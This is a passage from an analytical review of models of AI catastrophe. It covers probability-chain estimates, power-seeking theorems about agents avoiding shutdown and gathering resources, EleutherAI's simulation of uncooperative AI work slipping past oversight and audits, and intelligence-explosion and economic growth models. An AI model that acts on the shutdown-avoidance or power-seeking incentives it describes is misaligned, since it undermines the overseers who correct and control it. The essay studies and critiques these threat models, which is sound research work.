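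Grossi also describes how one safeguard could weaken another. After a frightening accident, governments might try to ban advanced AI, and research might lose its funding. If powerful AI arrived anyway, people would understand it less well than if research had continued, so oversight would be more likely to fail. Grossi suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents slowed research into safer reactors and left older designs running. A chain of probabilities can include this effect in the probability that oversight fails, but that number then combines cases where governments tried a ban with cases where they didn't. Anyone deciding whether to support a ban needs a separate probability for each case.

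### Whether the framing biases the answer

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that a long list of steps pushes the final estimate down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't get more than about 53% from six steps or 35% from ten, however strong the evidence.

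The reverse happens if we list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. The researcher Nate Soares takes catastrophe as the default and argues that avoiding it requires several such things. If there are six, a person who never gives any of them more than a 90% chance can't put survival above 53%, so they must put catastrophe at 47% or higher. If the six things were instead required for catastrophe, the same habit would keep their estimate of catastrophe at or below 53%. Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought that Carlsmith's framing leaned towards optimism, but that simply switching to the pessimistic one would be no better.

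Another cause is that people may not fully account for what the earlier steps imply. Splitting a step should not change the overall risk, since Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 could become two steps of about 63% each, which still multiply to 40%. But if someone instinctively gave 40% to both halves, the overall risk would fall from 5% to 2%.

Carlsmith replies that a short list has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to happen. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledges that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. In Froolow's survey, which is a slightly better test, respondents also estimated the chance of catastrophe directly. Their average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1%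 and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction the critics predict, but they are small next to the tenfold range that modest changes to the inputs can produce. The survey may understate the gaps, since the same people answered both kinds of question and could have tried to be consistent. Randomly assigning people to short or long lists would be a better test.

A list of premises can also leave out whole routes to catastrophe, so Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives of premise 2. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit his premises, but he leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* proposes estimating several categories of catastrophe separately and then combining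 them. It finds existential catastrophe about as likely when people keep control of AI as when they lose it.

Listing survival stories has the opposite weakness, because leaving out a way of surviving makes the risk look too high. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) gives the example of a world where many powerful AI systems, none aligned with human goals, keep one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story. They accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but a reason that isn't on it would be a surprise. The comparison is too generous, because we have seen people miss parties many times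 and know why they do, but nobody has yet seen a civilisation survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

Adding a story called "anything else" doesn't help much either. Grossi shows that giving it a 50% chance halves the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If "anything else" turned out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be about 0.4%. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the true risk without knowing what the stories are.

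Dung would use both methods together, with arguments for catastrophe supplying the lower bound and survival stories the upper bound. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful check, and models of AI catastrophe have few others. But it can detect an error only if both bounds are for the same outcome, and Carlsmith's 5% may include worlds in which AI systems rule but people keep their personal freedom. Someone would have to estimate how much of the 5% comes from those worlds before it could serve as a lower bound to compare with the survival stories' upper bound.

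## Models of AI systems taking control

Carlsmith used his own judgement to estimate the chance that AI systems will seek power. Other researchers have tried to derive it from an AI's goals and capabilities.

### An AI that can take everything

*A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* presents the simplest model, an exchange economy in which an AI that can kill the other consumers and take their goods never has a better option.

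This is an equilibrium only if the AI wants exactly what it ends up with at the going prices. If everyone else is dead, the AI owns all the goods, and at some set of prices it will choose to keep them all. Sparing people is equally good for the AI only if it would still get everything it wants, which might include all of the Earth's land and atmosphere.

The author concedes that the model assumes the AI can kill everyone. Economists often expect other AI systems to prevent this, much as people keep one another in check. The author replies that AI systems that all wanted us dead would probably find a way to coordinate and divide the gains. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't support it, because the model contains only one AI.

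The model also has no production, so the AI gains nothing from what people would go on to make. Suppose instead that the AI could either kill everyone and seize goods worth 40, or gain 3 a year by trading with living people. If it discounts future gains at 5% a year, the trade is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, and the AI does better by trading. If it gains only 1 a year, the trade is worth 20, and it does better by seizing the goods. The 40 has to include the value of whatever the AI could do with the land and energy that people use, so a very capable AI might still gain more by killing everyone.

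### Counting goals

The AI in the exchange economy always wants more of every good. Researchers have also tried to prove that AI systems with a much wider range of goals would seek power. These power-seeking theorems build on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money or staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may pursue them.

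*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2015) was an early attempt to model AI systems taking control. The model's world is divided into regions, and an agent decides how to distribute its resources among them. Its choices at one step determine what resources it has at the next. An agent that cares about only one region therefore has a reason to gather resources from the others and use them in that region.

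*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general setting. The agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward that depends on its current state, and always follows the best possible plan for collecting reward. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state.

Suppose we give each state a reward, then shuffle those rewards among the states in every possible way. A statement holds for "most goals" here if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many of the resulting assignments support it as contradict it.

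Suppose an agent can shut down permanently or stay on. If it stays on, it can move freely between two states, A and B, or settle in one of them. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, and the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on and settle in A |
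| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on and settle in B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on and settle in A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on and settle in B |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, and any three different rewards would give the same count. The proof starts with any list of rewards that makes shutdown best. Exchanging the rewards for shutdown and A gives A the highest reward, so the agent should stay on. Each list that favours shutdown is matched this way with a different list that favours staying on, so shutdown can never be best for more lists than staying on is. If the agent could settle in any of nine states by staying on, and all ten rewards were different, shutdown would be best for only one list in ten.

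Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies immediately can reach only the "game over" state, while a living one can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

They define the power of a state, s, as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over a range of goals:

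POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values reward one step later compared with now. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average reward for a single state. A has a power of 2/3, because the agent can stay there or move to B, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

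The result is weaker than it may sound, because it also applies to states other than shutdown. In the table, the agent also avoids A in four of the six cases. Turner and colleagues point out that the same theorem implies that a robot tends not to stand idle in any particular spot in a room. Shutdown differs from A only in that the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that wants to end up elsewhere must never enter it.

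The proofs also assume a perfect planner that can see the whole state of its world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the approach to agents that choose less than perfectly or learn from experience. But avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others.

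### From keeping options open to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized this gap most forcefully. He argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he raised three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues.

One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems support a different claim from the one needed to predict existential catastrophe. In the theorems, power is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and even an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it. For existential catastrophe to follow, AI systems would have to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad uses himself as an example of the difference. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it,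 because he also cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four states, then together with A and B there are six, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in two-thirds of the shuffled lists, so most goals now favour going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI systems safe, or a sophisticated AI would see that its four states are hardly different from being switched off. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but it undermines the original argument, because we could then infer little about what the AI will do from the number of states. This is a serious problem for using the theorems to make predictions, since the modeller decides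 how finely to divide the world.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that real goals don't come from shuffling a list of values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He also doesn't become more dangerous as we think of more crimes he could commit against her, although each one adds to the number of shuffled lists that favour crime. If training gives an AI even a moderately good grasp of morality, most of the shuffled goals may be unrealistic.

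As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but a short chat is weak evidence of how an AI would act on a long task with something to gain. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Neither side can settle this by proof, because it depends on how well training works.

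### What the theorems can still predict

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the idea without assuming rewards or a particular kind of environment. The agent in its model chooses a path through a decision tree and cares only about which outcome it reaches. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

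If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will choose that option with probability 1, and would even take a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

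Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could reliably predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the value of each option to two kinds of agent.

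| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while the other agent prefers to make its one good outcome more likely. We can't say which option gives an agent more power, in any sense that predicts its behaviour, without knowing something about its goals.

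Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve its goals almost fully, whatever they are, so most agents would be tempted to seek such power. Tarsney thinks the theorems are more informative about an AI with a good chance of taking over than about one among many rivals. The prediction is strongest when we already assume that the AI would probably succeed, as in the exchange economy model.

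Even then, one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and refuse to defer, which depends on their goals rather than on power itself.

The theorems still support only a limited prediction. If we know nothing about the goals of an AI that plans ahead, and it can keep its options open without giving anything up, it is at least as likely as not to do so. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. But the theorems don't establish that probability for any real system, because developers choose how to train it and nobody has derived how much training changes the odds.

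### A contest within the AI workforce

In 2026, the AI research group EleutherAI published a simulation that uses rates instead of goals. Its main author, David Johnston, wanted to know what happens as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

The simulation divides this work into two pools. Uncooperative work is work that a sufficiently good later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to make the next generation of AI misbehave too. Cooperative work would pass such an audit and tends to produce more cooperative work. One AI system can do both kinds, so Johnston counts tasks rather than systems. People and cooperative AI produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which he calls leakage. Oversight finds and corrects part of the misbehaviour.

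| Quantity | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misbehaviour that developers observe | 50% | A judgement based on tests of monitoring and on cybersecurity records |
| Share of AI work that is uncooperative today | 5% | An observed rate of about 2.5%, divided by 50% |
| Leakage, as a share of human and cooperative AI work | 6.2% | Calibrated to reproduce today's conditions |
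| Self-propagation of uncooperative work, relative to cooperative work | 1 | A starting assumption |
| Time for known misbehaviour to fall by half | 4 months | Audit scores published by Anthropic |

Johnston measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years, so faster AI progress brings the same result sooner. In the central case, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there.

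| | Today | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 500 | Close to 0 |
| New uncooperative labour from leakage | 37 | 5 |
| New uncooperative labour from self-propagation | 5 | 25 |
| Share of this that oversight stops | 28% | 19% |
| Uncooperative labour that gets through | 30 | 24 |
| All new labour | 592 | 96 |
| Uncooperative share of new labour | 5% | 25% |

At first, nearly all new uncooperative labour is accidental, and the large human workforce dilutes the part that reproduces itself. As AI outgrows that workforce, self-propagation becomes the main source of new uncooperative labour. Oversight also becomes less effective, partly because there is less cooperative labour to do it. The uncooperative share crosses 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. At recent growth rates, AI labour would reach that level roughly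 1.4 years after equalling human labour.

Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result.

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| Leakage is half as high | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work propagates about 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Developers put three times as much effort into monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known misbehaviour six times as fast | Just under 10% |
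| Only a tenth of misbehaviour can propagate itself | About 1.5% |
| Uncooperative work propagates 3–4% more effectively | Close to 100% |

Even extremely fast fixing leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can only fix what they have observed. Starting with less misbehaviour makes no lasting difference, since the simulation converges on the same long-run share.

The last and most worrying row of the table comes from *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston's companion post. Nobody has come close to measuring self-propagation to within 3–4%. Almost no misbehaviour propagates itself today, but the simulation treats all of it as self-propagating because Johnston expects self-propagation to become more common. He writes that he doesn't put much weight on the results as predictions.

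To allow for this uncertainty, EleutherAI ran the simulation many times with seven of the inputs drawn at random. In 35% of the runs, the long-run uncooperative share stayed below 10%. That figure depends heavily on the ranges chosen. Self-propagation was equally likely to take any value between 0.85 and 1.35, and more than 60% of that range is above the point where uncooperative AI takes over when every other input is at its central value. A range centred on 1 would probably have produced more good outcomes.

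Leakage might also change as AI becomes more capable, although the simulation holds it constant. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a new AI system turns against its developers quite suddenly. Johnston represents this as a jump in leakage to 90%. Keeping the uncooperative share near 10% would then take about thirty times as much monitoring and fixing. The assumption that leakage stays constant therefore matters at least as much as leakage's exact value today.

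### Auditing the same AI twice

The simulation predicts that improved audits should find more misbehaviour in an AI system that has not changed, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic publishes model cards, which report on the abilities and safety of its new models. Recent cards use an automated auditing tool called Petri to score both new and older models from 1 to 10 for misaligned behaviour. EleutherAI compared the same models' scores across cards and found that the scores tended to rise as the audits became more advanced.

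This suggests that earlier audits missed some misbehaviour, but newer cards also use newer AI judges, which may be stricter. A commenter on the companion post similarly argued that a rising count is weak evidence unless we know how often the audit flags innocent behaviour. Even if the extra misbehaviour is real, almost anyone who thinks audits are improving would have predicted it, so the finding doesn't help us decide whether the uncooperative share will settle at 5%, 25% or 100%.

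A more useful test would be whether observed misbehaviour starts to rise as AI does more of the work while oversight stays the same. In the simulation, the rise happens because self-propagation becomes more important. Overall, 35% of runs end well. The share is 60% among runs where the observed rate is no higher than today's when AI and human labour are equal, and 29% among runs where it is higher. But every run that ends well has a counterpart that ends badly, and their observed rates stay within two percentage points of each other indefinitely, so a clean record can't prove safety.

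Of these models, only EleutherAI's simulation produces a probability. Given the chosen input ranges, it finds a 65% chance that the uncooperative share of AI ends up above 10%. This is not the chance of takeover, because the equations leave out how people would respond and become unreliable once uncooperative AI is common. The power-seeking theorems show only a tendency, and converting it into a probability would require specifying how likely each goal is.

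## Models of explosive growth

EleutherAI's simulation measures time by the growth of AI labour, so putting dates on its results requires knowing how fast that labour will grow. Growth models estimate this rate, and some allow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating rate and years of progress happen in months.

### The feedback equation

Economists usually make two assumptions about research. More effort brings faster progress, and each discovery makes the next one harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply both to AI software:

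rate of improvement = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of the software, including algorithms and training data but not computer chips. E is research effort. λ sets how strongly effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β.

Suppose that people do all the research and λ and β are both 1. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software's quality doubles. To keep the growth rate constant, a company has to double its research staff each time quality doubles.

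Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to quality, or E = kA, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress gradually slows, and if they are equal, it continues at a steady rate. The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

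Chan and colleagues use central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on how fast software improvements have been reducing the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level.

| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Total time so far (months) | Growth rate afterwards, relative to today |
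|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 5.1 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress is therefore more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the pattern in the table continued forever, all the remaining doublings would take less than two more months, and A would become infinite about 19 months after the start. Chan and colleagues don't expect this to happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. At some point r has to fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

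### How researchers estimate r

The growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β, can hold steady while effort and quality both rise only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. This requires that λ × (growth of E) = β × (growth of A), so

r = λ ÷ β = (growth of A) ÷ (growth of E).

If software has been improving steadily, we can estimate r by dividing its growth rate by that of research effort. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of AI systems doubles about every 9.0 months and the number of research staff at leading AI companies about every 9.7 months, which gives an r of 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates.

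| Source of the data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That estimate and the second one for computer vision come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues averaged their results for three fields to get λ and β.

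The 17-month figure is less certain than r because it depends on the difference λ − β, whereas r is the ratio λ ÷ β, which determines whether progress accelerates at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains, for the economy as a whole, why the two parameters are hard to separate: research may become less productive per person because there are more researchers or because the remaining ideas are harder. A λ of 1.40 also looks high, since it means that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most versions of the equation cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, β would be 0.72, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

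Chan and colleagues name several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly in the years that the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would make r higher. Economists have also tested the equation mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

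### Computing power and time

The feedback equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes it by making research effort depend on both labour and computing power. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is high, a company with plenty of researchers can manage with fewer experiments by designing them better, but if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

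Whitfill and Wu hold computing power fixed and find a different condition for an explosion in each of three cases. Written in terms of λ and β, they are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β, as in the simple equation |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

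If λ were 1.40 and β were 1.01, the middle condition would hold only if the weight on computing power were below about 28%. The last condition is much harder to meet. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. If computing power and labour are good substitutes, a company should buy much more computing power per employee. The companies did, which gave a σ of 2.58. But models grew so much over those years that experiments at close to full size became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. When they counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, σ came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values,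 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An explosion is possible under one estimate and almost ruled out under the other. Neither estimate is reliable, because both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second estimate, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The underlying question is whether small experiments can show what will work in a full-size model. If they can't, more efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it makes the full-size model bigger in the same proportion as it reduces the computing power that experiments need.

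Training time is another limit. The ninth doubling in the table takes about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "generation time" for the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. It shows that software quality can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Developers can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far this can go. Growth could still be very fast without reaching infinity. For example, if the growth rate rose only with the logarithm of A, A would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also comes to 1.39 with these estimates, but only because β is so close to 1.

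### Better AI researchers or more of them

Ord also points out that the standard equation describes an "efficiency explosion", in which AI can already do research as well as people and the number of copies keeps growing. He considers this a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that the equation assumes enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

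Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit research output. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in the central case. If AI can do half of them, even unlimited computing power would increase research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks, and their total output stops growing.

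The returns to efficiency are 1.07, as given earlier, and an explosion requires more than 1. To estimate the returns to capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the hardest tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that AI can't yet do, and attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software. The resulting estimate of the returns to capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

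When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Like the 35% of good outcomes in EleutherAI's simulation, this figure depends on the ranges chosen, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing power used in experiments, so an explosion could fail to occur for the reason Whitfill and Wu give, even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

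The draws are more useful for deciding what to measure. No explosion occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

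### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to put dates on these events. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and learning from experiments. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers' taste and can replace a company's whole research staff.
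3. AI improves itself without human help until it surpasses human experts in virtually every field and then becomes superintelligent.

The start of the third stage corresponds to the takeoff period. By then companies have more coding help than they can use, because they lack the computing power to run all the experiments they could write. They can still learn more from each experiment if AI chooses better ones. Progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the same condition as the one relating λ and β, with research taste in place of the number of researchers.

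Users can change the model's parameters, only some of which come from data. The rest are what its builders call "intuitive guesses". The guess that most affects the speed of takeoff is the rate at which AI's research taste improves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sets it at 3.0, while his colleague Eli Lifland sets it at 2.1. AI Futures Project found that if Kokotajlo adopted Lifland's value and kept everything else the same, the time from automated coding to superintelligence would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years.

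The model replaced an earlier one behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. Critics objected that the earlier model let time horizons grow faster than exponentially. This assumption can produce an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total, whether AI starts with tasks that take a minute or an hour.

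AI Futures Project replied that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the trend has to go to infinity at some point. That is a reasonable argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. The project kept the assumption and let users switch it off. In August 2026 it acknowledged that disagreement over the assumption could lead to vastly different predictions, and added two other ways of estimating when coding will be automated. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates.

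The project did concede another error in the earlier model, which had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Correcting this was the main reason the 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier one had. The forecasts have since become earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

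A larger revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance. Their new model had underestimated early speed-ups, after they had spent a year correcting for an earlier model that overestimated them.

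All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. To update the model, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but METR's estimate of the speed-up influenced the new forecasts most, and its range is wide. If the true speed-up is near 1.3, the update kept the wrong simulations.

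### From AI software to the whole economy

Faster software progress doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual economic growth over a decade. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy would be 23% larger after ten years under the lowest forecast and 16 times as large under the highest. The analysis attributes this range to three disagreements.

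Forecasters disagree about which work AI can do. The economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. He expects AI to affect only about 5% of output and to raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Anton Korinek, another economist, treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep moving up it. In some of his scenarios, growth reaches 18% a year, more than 200 times Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.07% a year. AI Frontiers gives the difference as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate.

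They also disagree about how fast businesses and public services will adopt AI. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects barely 0.5. The OECD's economists give more weight to obstacles such as regulation and legal liability. For instance, an AI system may read medical scans better than most radiologists, but a hospital still has to know who is liable if it misses a tumour.

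The last disagreement is over whether AI can automate innovation, and it is the only one that involves a feedback loop. The first two could produce very different forecasts even if explosive growth were impossible. Past inventions such as electricity made countries permanently richer without permanently raising their growth rates. If AI can produce new ideas, the number of researchers no longer depends on population, and growth could keep accelerating as it does in the feedback equation.

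### One framework for rival assumptions

Forecasts built on different models are hard to compare, so *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) feeds different assumptions into a single model of the American economy. The main inputs are the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The model uses these to project output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues chose three sets of inputs that roughly reproduce the range of published forecasts.

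| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Similar published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu and the OECD |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Banks and consultancies in 2023, including Goldman Sachs |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Models of AGI-driven growth |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher.

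Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They aim to show what someone has to believe about AI to expect a given result. They also asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs, such as when AI will be able to do various cognitive tasks and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job. The median answers led to roughly the "substantial" scenario. Two people with different growth forecasts can compare their inputs to find where they disagree, but they can't yet tell who is right because the scenarios barely diverge until after 2027.

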